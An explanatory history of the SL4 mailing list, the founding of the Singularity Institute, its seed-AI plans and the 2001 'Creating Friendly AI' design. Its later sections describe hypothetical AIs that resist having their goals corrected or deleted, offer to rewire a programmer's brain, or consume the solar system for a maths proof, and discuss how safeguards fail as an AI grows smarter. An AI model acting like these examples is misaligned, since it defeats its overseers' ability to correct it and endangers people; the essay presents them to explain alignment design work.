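# The SL4 mailing list and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2001: seed AI, the Sysop scenario and "Creating Friendly AI"

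## What was SL4, and why was the Singularity Institute founded in the same year?

SL4 was an email list for people who took it for granted that someone would build an AI smarter than any human and wanted to discuss how to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then 20, started the list in February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that intended to build such an AI itself. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Both the list and the Institute grew out of an older email list, Extropians, where Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met.

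### The Singularity

The idea in the Institute's name came from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

The blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces SIAI's definition of the Singularity as the moment when technology produces a smarter-than-human mind, whether by enhancing a human brain, linking a brain directly to computers, or building an AI. The definition also claims that human forecasts break down once smarter minds exist, just as physics breaks down at the center of a black hole, and that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, so the effect snowballs. A person could accept either claim without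 the other. The first makes planning difficult, because nobody can aim for a good Singularity if nothing past it is predictable. SIAI's later work needed at least the AI's goals to stay predictable.

SIAI chose AI from the three routes, and specifically a "seed AI", an AI that can understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one easier, such a system might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability very quickly. This rapid rise is called a "hard takeoff".

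The founders saw all this as a forecast about the world and disliked hearing it treated as a movement. In September 2000, Extropians members were debating what to call the movement's followers, and someone proposed "Vernans", after Vinge. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* that the Singularity's inventors and promoters were beside the point, and that what mattered was "the physical event in our physical future".

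### The Extropians list and its offshoots

The Extropians were technological optimists, mostly libertarian, and in the 1990s their mailing list was one of the few places to argue seriously about nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence. Its members also discussed many other subjects. The archive's subject index for August 2000, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, on topics that include carbon nanotubes, gun laws, the safety of soy and Burning Man.

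Yudkowsky first tried to start a more focused list in the spring of 1999. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody present with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list was for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Yudkowsky vetted every applicant and wanted members with "time, brains, influence, or money". Because brains were in better supply than money, he wrote in the charter that he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, explained that people who only wanted to read were also welcome if they were trying to bring the Singularity about.

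The list almost certainly launched on April 11, 1999, a month later than the charter says. The charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives March 11, 1999, but March 11 was a Thursday that year. April 11 was a Sunday, and when Yudkowsky announced the list on April 5, he asked people not to post before that date.

The charter barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle. It also barred any question that did not bear on an immediate choice, and allowed philosophy, ethics and morality only as a brief mention when someone objected to a specific proposal or suggested a principle worth popularizing. Debate over opinion pieces was limited too. According to the archive's fuller copy of the 1999 announcement, a member could respond once to an article and its author could answer once, after which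 the argument had to move to the Extropians list or become a new article. A list devoted to hastening superintelligence thus sent the question of whether the result would be good to a different list, although two years later that question took up most of SIAI's published work.

SL4 was a looser forum. Its first email went out on February 6, 2000, according to Timelines, and its name refers to a scale of "future shock levels" that Yudkowsky had devised. Level zero covers the technology an average person already lives with. Level three includes nanotechnology and human-level AI, and level four covers the Singularity and whatever follows it. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the scale was based on the idea that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know.

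People misunderstood the scale almost at once. In an October 2000 post to Extropians, Yudkowsky complained that it was supposed to measure "what *didn't* shock you anymore", but nearly everyone was using it to describe what fascinated them. By the original measure, New Agers came out at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. The difference matters for a mailing list because people who find superintelligence thrilling tend to post about their excitement, while people who are used to the idea can start on the details.

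The rules followed from this. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, which preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". He wrote this two years after the list began, so the early rules may have been less settled, but it fits what he had been telling the Extropians. When Max More, a leading Extropian, defended a stop-gap approval procedure meant to keep out troublemakers, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, predicted that it would kill the list, whose main use was as a meeting point for futurists. He argued that the list instead needed moderators "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have". This is nearly the reverse of the 1999 design, which restricted who could join but had no moderation.

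Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, also wanted a cleaner version of the Extropians list, as Yudkowsky did. On February 5, 2000, the day before SL4's first email, Assange (2000) asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version without the paranoiacs and the Area 51 enthusiasts. Nothing connects his request to SL4, and the timing is probably a coincidence. Relations between the two lists stayed friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first live chat in 2002.

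### What people posted

Some of the early posts were well below level four. On March 12, 2000, a member named Patrick forwarded a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could cause "something like extinction" within two generations, because self-replicating technologies are hard to recall and would let lone individuals cause mass destruction. Greg A (2000), who ran a company called Fact Technologies, replied three weeks later in *Re: washington post article*. Greg A proposed that humanity extend its control of the universe through automation, using technology such as Fact Technologies' own, while restraining the growth enough to keep people human. The example given was a voicemail assistant about as competent as a high-school intern. The proposal does not answer Joy's warning, because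 it never addresses self-replication or lone attackers.

*New Chip Mimics Human Brain* (turbocrazed, 2000), another post from that spring and summer, is an Associated Press story forwarded without comment. Researchers had built a fingernail-sized circuit that imitated some of the brain's wiring, but according to the story, artificial circuits with the brain's abilities were at least 50 years away.

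The level of discussion rose when Ben Goertzel joined. He was developing an AI system called Webmind and had read Yudkowsky's design document "Coding a Transhuman AI". The two discussed on SL4 how to make an AI benevolent, and Yudkowsky described their differences in an October 2000 report to the Extropians list. Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that would grow smarter slowly and keep working within a human economy, while Yudkowsky expected "very-rapid-transcendence", the hard takeoff. Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade Goertzel or to get agreement that designers should prepare for the fast case anyway. The fallback is the better argument because it does not depend on who is right about speed. Safeguards that can survive a fast rise should also survive a slow one, though they may take more work than a slow one requires.

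Goertzel also worried about what would happen over many generations of machines. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, which contains messages from January 2001 addressed to "sysopmind" (the name of the site that hosted SL4's archive), Goertzel granted that the first AIs able to replicate without human help would probably want to pass on their friendliness, but doubted that this would still be true 99 generations later.

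By April 2001 members were discussing whether to build a seed AI as an open-source project and how SIAI should handle the press. Arctic Fox (2001) mentioned both threads to Adrian Tymes in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*. Tymes had argued from experience with complex systems that Yudkowsky would have to publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build from.

The other members of SL4 are harder to identify. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* lists the cryptographer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and More and Goertzel as big names of the time, but is unsure which of them were on the list. The memoir also describes Yudkowsky arguing on SL4 that advanced AI was dangerous by default, though he may have made that argument only in later years. Timelines dates his realization that a superintelligence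 would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003.

The archive cannot settle every such question. It survives as a mirror whose pages are stamped July 2013, and some of the damage is visible. The post about the brain-like chip has the subject line "(unknown)" and stray Chinese characters in place of apostrophes. Less visibly, the mirror's copy of a 2004 bulletin in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson 2004) gives the executive director's email address at a domain that the organization adopted only in 2013, so somebody must have rewritten addresses across the old posts. A link in a post from 2000 is therefore not evidence of what its author linked to. Much of the rest of the record consists of messages on the Extropians list in which SL4 members reported what they had been discussing.

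### The Institute

The plan for an organization was older than SL4. On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed "the creation of an institution" to bring about the Singularity. It also proposed starting an AI industry and developing the software as open source. By September 1, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the document obsolete. He cited the founding of SIAI and a change in AI strategy that came with the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" that May.

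The change of strategy explains much of why a tiny nonprofit seemed adequate to the job. Yudkowsky had once pictured the Singularity as a distant celebration for which the whole human race would pool its computers. By January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, wrote of having "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Part of his reasoning was that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what is really a sequence of steps. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if its processor ran at 200 cycles a second. A fast chip can do the steps in order, so Yudkowsky concluded that human-level intelligence needed three or four orders of magnitude less computing power than previously thought. That would lower an older estimate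 mentioned in the same post from 10^17 operations a second to between 10^13 and 10^14.

Samantha Atkins, another Extropians member, asked for a write-up, evidence and "hopefully some peer-review". Yudkowsky declined to provide them, saying the task was only to pick the best available argument and make a best guess. The argument gives a reason to think that some of the brain's parallelism makes up for slow parts, but does not show how much. A factor of a thousand or more depends on what share of thinking is sequential underneath, and the post has no figure for that.

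The Institute also needed money, which Brian and Sabine Atkins provided. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had spent years on the Extropians list alongside Yudkowsky. Accounts of the founding day differ. Timelines gives July 27, 2000 and names all three founders. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on SIAI, gives July 22, places the event in Atlanta and leaves out Sabine Atkins. We can be confident of the month because on August 2 Yudkowsky (2000), in *Research Fellowship rules?*, asked the Extropians list what paperwork the new Institute needed. Several people had advised against having any employees, so Yudkowsky would hold a fellowship instead. Later that day, Yudkowsky added that this arrangement would do until SIAI launched a project with several programmers.

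The Atkinses supported the fellowship until November 2002, when their personal finances forced them to stop. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as $24,000 a year plus rent-free housing on their property, and estimates that replacing the whole package would cost about $32,000. It is unclear whether the terms were the same in 2000, and *SIAI—An Examination*, a later review of the Institute's tax forms, has no financial data for 2000 or 2001. Even so, SIAI in these years was largely one researcher supported by the Atkinses.

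In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, asked whether SIAI meant to research the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky's answer survives as a quotation in a reply by Brian Atkins (2000): "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that analysis had reached the point where this course was "known to be significantly more promising" than any other. This was a strong claim for an organization that was less than two months old and had not yet hired a programmer. Atkins, signing as Director, added only that the futurist John Smart was taking care of the "other stuff", such as conferences and spreading the idea.

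SIAI's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines dates that wording to 2000–2006, but the financial record has a gap, so its use in the first year is less certain than the wording itself. The September statement does not include the word "Friendly", perhaps because the founders took it for granted. That October, Atkins (2000) told the Extropians in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* that when Yudkowsky speaks of the Singularity, "he means a friendly one". By the following spring, SIAI had made this aim explicit. In an announcement carried in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said it was analyzing seed AI and "goal architectures for benevolence" and starting to advocate Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would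 become the first AI beyond human level.

Samantha Atkins had also asked in January 2001 where the development plans, the funding and the staff were, writing "Where is the beef?" Yudkowsky softened his claim slightly, replying that he had said "I thought I knew how to do it". He said SIAI would first get tax-exempt status, then make the design concrete enough for very capable engineers to begin work, then find the money and the engineers, and then start. The first step was complete by April 8, 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the Institute was a public charity and could take tax-deductible donations.

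## How was a self-improving AI supposed to be built?

Yudkowsky's first full plan, the January 2000 strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*, began with a new programming language and an AI industry, and reached the self-improving AI only near the end. He thought that no single team with a realistic budget could write a whole mind, so the software industry would have to do much of the work. He aimed to finish by 2010 and preferably by 2005, though he did not think these were the most likely dates. He set these deadlines because he expected nanotechnology to become capable of destroying humanity and wanted a superintelligence to exist first.

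### The plan of January 2000

Volunteers would start with Flare, a programming language designed to make programs easier to extend and easier for other programs to analyze. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky would design Aicore, an open-source framework for AI software. A company that wanted an AI to analyze its cash flow would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply general skills such as planning, prediction and spotting anomalies. Yudkowsky thought AI companies had repeatedly failed by promising to replace human experts. He wanted to sell "mundane AI" that helped programmers find bugs and made software cheaper to write.

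This commercial product was also a step toward a seed AI, because both need to understand programs. After years of use on other people's code, Aicore should be able to translate any program into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. It could then read and optimize its own code, a stage Yudkowsky called the "self-optimizing compiler". He doubted this would be enough, since an AI could know many coding tricks and still be unable to do scientific research. A final project, Elisson, would try to add the missing creativity. If Elisson looked promising but needed more hardware, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars.

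Yudkowsky had worked out this sequence backwards from his 1998 design for a seed AI. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year of starting and expected no substantial base of Aicore users for at least four years. The schedule then allowed six years for the rest of the work, including the mind itself. He gave no estimates for those later stages and thought it pointless to try, so the six years seem to be what was left before 2010.

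SIAI dropped most of this soon after its founding, largely because Yudkowsky's new theory of seed AI made the job look smaller. Under the new plan, a private research team would build the AI in three stages, not in the open and perhaps without an AI industry. Yudkowsky kept the old plan as a fallback.

Yudkowsky gave another reason in September 2000, when Samantha Atkins challenged him on the Extropians list. Atkins asked what right SIAI had to keep useful technology private, and why a small group thought it could catch every mistake without help from other programmers. Yudkowsky replied that he had begun to worry about half-finished seed AI, mostly because of the economic disruption it might cause. He also said that few people had understood his design and that nobody had extended it. If so, he had little to gain from volunteers, but this does not answer the point about mistakes, because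 a design that few outsiders can follow needs more checking than most.

### From code to thought

Yudkowsky set out the new theory in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" (CaTAI). He announced it to the Extropians on May 18, 2000, writing "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky 2000, in *SITE*). SIAI released another long document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (GISAI), exactly a year later.

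In Yudkowsky's theory, a mind is built in layers. As he summarized it in April 2001, programmers write sensory modalities in code, concepts grow out of the modalities, structures of concepts make up thoughts, and thoughts make up intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) kept this order and named the top layer "deliberation".

A sensory modality is a system for perceiving one kind of thing, as the visual cortex does for sight. Programmers have to supply it because, in CaTAI's example, people are not born knowing about butterflies but are born with a visual cortex that lets them see and remember them. A concept is something the AI learns from such experience and can use to recognize things and to imagine them. Yudkowsky's example of a thought was "green hotdog". The concept "hotdog" produces a mental picture, "green" changes it, and the mind can then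 inspect the resulting image. Deliberation strings such thoughts together to solve a problem.

Older AI programs had only part of this structure. A typical one might represent a light bulb by a token named "light-bulb", with links to other tokens, but the program could not picture a bulb or learn what one was. Yudkowsky thought such programs had the grammar of thought but no concepts.

A seed AI would also have a sense that humans lack, a "codic cortex" for perceiving computer code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) illustrates this with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads the program line by line, soon loses track of the details, and then has to reason about what each part is supposed to do. The AI would see all of the code at once, within the limits of its working memory, and would notice a missing safety check the way a person sees an edge. One way to build this sense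 would be to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to give the AI a rough picture of what the line does.

Four days earlier, Hal Finney (2000) had objected that nobody can improve a device without knowing what it is for. He compared the codic cortex to the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novels, animals that improve a coffee maker by instinct though they have never tasted coffee. He expected an unintelligent piece of a brain to do no better than the optimizing compilers that programmers already had. Yudkowsky largely granted this, explaining that the codic cortex only perceives code, is helpless on its own, and depends on the higher layers for any idea of purpose. This division of labor is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part, supplying the purpose, to the layers he least knew how to build.

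Dan Fabulich (2000) defended the design with a passage from CaTAI, which argues that intelligence has many parts, each with a narrower job than "being intelligent", so an AI can improve one part at a time against a clear test. For instance, it could speed up its memory search without ever defining intelligence. This works well for existing parts, but inventing a new one is harder because the AI would first have to see what was missing.

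### Did the AI need readable source code?

Other critics doubted that people should design the layers by hand at all. Matt Gingell (2000) suggested connecting a sufficiently powerful learning system to raw pixels and letting it discover objects, cause and effect, and planning for itself. If that worked, he wrote, it would solve the problem of general intelligence and make self-improvement in source code "a historical footnote".

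In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (2001), Jim Fehlinger raised a similar doubt, drawing on neuroscience. He collected passages from CaTAI in which Yudkowsky attacked the old style of AI, with its neat symbols and rules, and others in which Yudkowsky seemed to rely on it. Fehlinger argued that Yudkowsky had seen that the neat approach was in trouble but could not give it up without giving up self-improvement, because a seed AI must have source code it can read in order to rewrite itself. Fehlinger asked what would happen if a mind turned out to have no "neural source code".

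Yudkowsky answered that intelligence needs "lots and lots of major tricks", and that the debate over symbols and neural networks had produced mostly sloppy reasoning. He pointed to the four layers above the code as proof that his design was not a simple symbolic one. I don't think this meets the objection, which was about whether a working mind would be legible enough to edit, because all four layers could still be unreadable. CaTAI had conceded that direct human readability might be too much to expect.

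Today's leading AI systems are closer to Gingell's proposal. Training sets billions of numbers in a neural network, and neither the developers nor the system can read those numbers like source code. When these systems speed up AI research, they mainly write software and run experiments that help produce later systems, whereas the seed AI described in 2000 would have edited its own hand-written design.

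### The milestones

In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) gave the most concrete account of how the work would go. Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the AI's parts should first work separately and then produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the system until it produced that thought, but they could not write special code for that one case.

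The programmers would work on concepts next. They might hand-code the concept "three billiard balls" as a remembered example plus a way to match its balls one-to-one with the balls in view. Then they would delete the concept, put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, and see whether the AI formed it again without help. The next concepts would be "three" and finally "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that an AI partway through this sequence could learn tic-tac-toe.

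Deleting the concept is a good test because it separates what the AI has learned from what its programmers installed. The list also shows that the project was at an early stage, since Yudkowsky said he had left out memory, the sensory modalities and "whole bunches of stuff", including things that had to come before the first milestone.

All of these milestones belonged to the first of three stages, which aimed at general intelligence. In the second, the AI would use that intelligence to understand and redesign itself, replacing its original program with machine code it wrote itself. The third would be more like teaching than programming, and would bring the AI's skills to human level and beyond. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10% and making the AI Friendly the other 10%.

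### Why expect a hard takeoff?

Self-improvement could take so little of the developers' effort because the AI was supposed to do most of the work. Each gain in intelligence would make it better at improving its code. Yudkowsky wrote in an early definition of seed AI that this growth would continue until the AI ran out of hardware or became smart enough to create nanotechnology, which it could use to build more hardware.

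The fullest version of the argument, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), is older than SIAI. It replies to Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would jump straight to superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's account, "power" and "efficiency" together determine an AI's intelligence. Power is the computing power available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that power. Greater intelligence in turn lets the AI write more efficient code.

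The question is how much of each gain comes back. Suppose that an improvement adds one unit of intelligence, that the smarter AI then finds improvements worth *r* units, and that each later round returns the same fraction. The total gain is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* at one half, for example, the AI ends up two units smarter and stops improving. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something changes. Yudkowsky called this threshold the "Transcend Point". Whether an AI reaches it depends on its skill at rewriting itself and on its computing power. Even a well-designed AI may gain too little from each rewrite if its hardware is too weak.

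Yudkowsky expected growth to be uneven. An AI that could only tune its existing parts would get stuck, as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had when it could not program new domains for itself. Once the AI understood its own architecture, it could invent new parts, and *r* would jump. In a 1998 exchange on the Extropians list, he described the result as a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks".

More's doubt can be put in these terms too. All humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at about that level. Yudkowsky admitted that, put this way, More's view began to sound "almost inevitable". He replied that genes direct the wiring of human brains, so human intelligence has never fed back into its own design, and the level where evolution left humans is little evidence of where a self-rewriting AI would stop. I find this a convincing answer to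 More, but it only removes a reason to expect a halt at human level, without showing that *r* would be above 1 there.

Yudkowsky's argument relied on the advantages of combining human-style thought with machine speed. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. When Kasparov wondered how to get a queen to a certain square, the machine would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. A programmer with the same kind of help should be much better than the humans who wrote the AI. But he allowed that an AI with an unlucky balance of power and efficiency might stay at human level for up to ten years.

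By January 2000 Yudkowsky was more confident. He called an AI that stayed at human level a "low-probability event" and offered as evidence that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. This is weak evidence, since Neanderthals died out long before computers existed.

An AI could keep improving without improving very fast, because the value of *r* determines whether the process continues but not how long each round takes. If each round makes an AI 10% more capable, it needs about 24 rounds to become ten times as capable. That takes less than a month at one day per round, but 12 years at six months per round. Rewriting a few lines of code might take seconds, but testing a new design for a mind could take much longer, and some improvements might have to wait for new hardware.

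Later rounds may also be harder. Yudkowsky worried about this in another part of the 2000 plan, a worldwide pool in which AI programs would share their improvements. He wondered whether all the "easy wins" would come in the first two days, with nothing interesting after that. The same could happen to a single AI rewriting itself. If it finds the easiest improvements first, *r* falls as it goes, unless it becomes intelligent enough to make up for the added difficulty.

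In 2001, Yudkowsky told SL4 that a hard takeoff begins when an AI no longer needs significant human input to improve and will not halt until it is well beyond human intelligence. This definition doesn't mention speed, so an AI that took ten years to get there would qualify, although people would have a lot of time to respond, unlike in the usual picture of a hard takeoff.

In 1998, someone asked Yudkowsky what his estimates of very fast growth were based on, and he answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Nobody had built it, so he had no measurement of *r* to cite. Fifteen years later, his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue and noted that there had been very little attempt to treat it formally.

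The 2001 milestones contain a more cautious argument, which I think is stronger. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but did not know which of them were necessary. An AI has advantages that humans lack, so it might take off without some ability that humans need. Its builders therefore could not conclude from a missing ability that they were safe. Even someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely has a reason to prepare early.

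### Flare

Yudkowsky wanted to start with Flare because it was the easiest part of the original plan. He wrote that early AI work did not need Flare, since it could use the existing language Python. But ordinary programmers could understand Flare and contribute to it, and an institute that hoped to grow needed some successes along the way. He admitted to "aggravated vaporware", since he had half a megabyte of notes and no finished design. More than a year later, in April 2001, Mitchell Porter was still telling would-be volunteers that they could work from CaTAI even though Flare had no specifications.

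The Flare language was to be based on XML, a format that stores information in labeled elements that can contain other elements. Many programs keep their data in XML, but Flare would also use it for the program itself and for the program's state, meaning everything the computer tracks while the program runs. Yudkowsky called Flare "annotative" because any module could attach a labeled note to any element. Other modules would look for the labels they were written to handle and ignore the rest.

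An element labeled "sentence" might hold a number of years inside a "prison" object and a string of words inside a "speech" object. A module can use the element's place in the tree to distinguish the two. If someone adds a parole module that attaches a note labeled "earliest release" to the prison sentence, the module that calculates the sentence's length still works because it doesn't use the new label. In a language with fixed record layouts, the programmer might have to change the definition of a sentence and then repair other code that relied on the old one.

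A seed AI could use the same method on its own program, for example by labeling a slow loop with its purpose and how often it runs. Two modules can still break each other if they use the same label for different things, or if one changes a label that the other depends on.

Much of this already existed in Lisp, the traditional language of AI research. Lisp programs are themselves lists, so one Lisp program can read and rewrite another. Yudkowsky acknowledged the resemblance when he wrote that XML was to Flare what lists are to Lisp. The best argument for Flare is that it would have used labels everywhere, including in the program and its running state. Code often finds an item in a list by its position, so an extra item can cause errors, whereas code that looks for a label is unaffected. Lisp programmers often use labeled lists too, but Lisp doesn't require them. Consistent labeling could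 help when thousands of strangers are extending the same software, as they would have been in the plan of January 2000, but it matters much less to a small private team.

SIAI launched the Flare programming language as an open-source project on July 23, 2001, after giving up on open-source development for the AI itself. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", although he still called the language necessary. The plan was for small pieces of Flare code to do much of the AI's early work. The AI's own thoughts would gradually replace them, and eventually the AI would stop using Flare and run on machine code it had written. SIAI cancelled Flare in 2003, before it was ready to write a seed AI in the language.

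## How was the AI supposed to be kept benevolent?

A seed AI that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals, so good intentions at the start would not be enough. SIAI released its answer, a near-book-length design document called *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), on June 15, 2001, after circulating several drafts. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safeguard that worked only while the AI was unintelligent or misinformed, since an AI that kept improving would outgrow it. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. His design therefore called for an AI that wanted to be benevolent and would help its programmers fix their mistakes. He thought mistakes were nearly certain, so he wrote little about defining good behavior and much more about how an AI could keep learning it.

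### Would an AI be selfish?

Yudkowsky thought that a designed AI would have no self-interest to suppress unless somebody added it. Many people expected an intelligent machine to put itself first and eventually rebel, but he thought they were reasoning from human nature. Evolved animals have self-centered goals because natural selection acts mainly on individuals, and a designed AI has no such history. He imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning around to see what was behind it. The AI might still protect its own hardware, as a person takes care of a useful computer, but only because the hardware helps it do something else.

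Yudkowsky also explained rebellion as a product of evolution. In ancestral tribes, people who resented low status and sometimes overthrew the chief got more food and better mates. He argued that a machine would not develop that resentment by accident.

This is a good reason not to expect hatred or wounded pride from an AI, but an AI can be dangerous without either. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, as Yudkowsky himself showed later in the document. The argument also assumes that people write the AI's mind from scratch. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up selfish patterns of behavior without having evolved them.

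### One goal at the top

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal. All its other goals are subgoals, which it values only as far as it expects them to lead to Friendliness. The AI improves itself, for example, because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more. Programmers who want it to concentrate on self-improvement should explain this connection to it and never make self-improvement a separate goal.

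Subgoals are therefore not desirable in themselves. If the AI discovers that fulfilling a user's request would hurt people, doing so stops being desirable at all, rather than being outweighed by Friendliness. The same reasoning applies to a popular horror story of the time, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computers, killing everyone. An AI that wanted the proof only for people's benefit would have no reason to do this.

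That solves the problem only if the AI knows what benefits people. Yudkowsky used imaginary conversations to show what could go wrong. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer protests, but the AI refuses to change its goal because that would mean fewer copies. The programmer then designs an AI whose real goal is to satisfy the programmer, and it offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

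### Treating a correction as evidence

The AI that makes copies resists correction because it is certain of its goal. In Yudkowsky's simple version of the problem, an AI has three goals and the programmers want to delete one. The AI stops them so that its future self will pursue all three of its current goals instead of only two.

His remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. The programmers know more about Friendliness than the AI does, so what they type is evidence about it. An AI that is 90% sure of its current description has a reason to listen to them, because the description might leave something out. It also has no reason to edit the description into something easier to achieve, since changing its beliefs about Friendliness wouldn't change Friendliness itself, just as changing its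 beliefs about the sky wouldn't change the sky.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from CFAI. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that an act it is planning is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to 95% of unFriendly acts and, because they are sometimes mistaken, to 10% of Friendly ones. Out of 1,000 such acts, 900 are Friendly and draw 90 objections, and 100 are unFriendly and draw 95. If the AI hears an objection, the chance that the act is Friendly is

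90 / (90 + 95) ≈ 49%.

One objection has lowered the AI's confidence from near-certainty to about 50%. The AI should wait and ask, since asking takes little effort and the act may be irreversible. If a second programmer objects for independent reasons, its confidence falls to about 9%.

In Yudkowsky's own example, the AI also starts out 90% sure that the act is Friendly, but one objection makes it 99.9% sure that the act is *un*Friendly. It expects the programmers to catch 90% of unFriendly acts, slightly fewer than in the illustration above. The objection has a much stronger effect mainly because the AI expects them to object wrongly to only one Friendly act in 10,000.

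The AI's trust in its programmers was therefore crucial, but it learned that trust from the programmers themselves, a circularity Yudkowsky acknowledged. He pointed out that the AI could check how often their statements turned out to be true, but that their reassurances would be useless once it had an independent reason to doubt them, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same things. He warned programmers not to exaggerate their confidence and, above all, not to lie, since one lie about something basic could discredit nearly everything they had taught the AI. Checking works better for facts than for morals, though, because programmers who are always right about physics could still be wrong about what is good.

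He called a further limit the "Bayesian Boundary". A superintelligence might understand its programmers so well that it could predict everything they would say, and it would then learn nothing new from an actual objection. Past that point, the AI would have to care about the reasons for an objection, whether or not anyone made it.

### Learning the reasons

Yudkowsky called those reasons "shapers". A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral beliefs, such as the principle that people are equal or the more basic habit of expecting a reason when someone gets special treatment. An "anchor" is a judgment whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, often because the programmers don't either. They may feel that an act is wrong but give a bad argument for why. An AI that knew only the argument would drop the judgment once the argument failed, but an AI that had the judgment as an anchor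 would look for a better reason for it.

This "shaper/anchor semantics" is meant to stop the programmers' moral errors from becoming permanent. Another part of the document describes an imaginary planet that illustrates the idea. Its inhabitants fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, but both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A programmer there might teach an AI that people should drive on the left, when statistics show that driving on the right is safer. An AI that had learned only the rule would keep everyone on the left, but one that had learned the reason for it would still want fewer accidents, so it would correct the factual mistake and switch to the right.

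Yudkowsky hoped that this would also make the result independent of who built the AI. If the AI traced moral beliefs back far enough, it would reach causes that nearly all humans share. He expected selfishness to cancel out when the AI combined everyone's values, because each person favors somebody different, while altruism would add up like the light in a laser. This may work for individual selfishness, but it works less well for prejudice, because if the members of a large group all favor that group, their bias would add up too.

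The method also needs an AI that is good at philosophy. Yudkowsky admitted that a young AI's guesses about shapers might be useless, and that a hard takeoff might become possible before they improved.

### When the design itself is wrong

An AI could learn both what people value and why, and still have a badly designed goal system. Yudkowsky's answer was "causal validity semantics", in which the AI regards itself as the product of human intentions that may have been carried out wrongly. Someone who types "frqendly" instead of "friendly" sees the *q* as an accident and corrects it. The AI should do the same with a bug, or with a theory of goals that fails to do what its programmers intended. Even if the programmers told it that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, it should be able to agree and rewrite itself.

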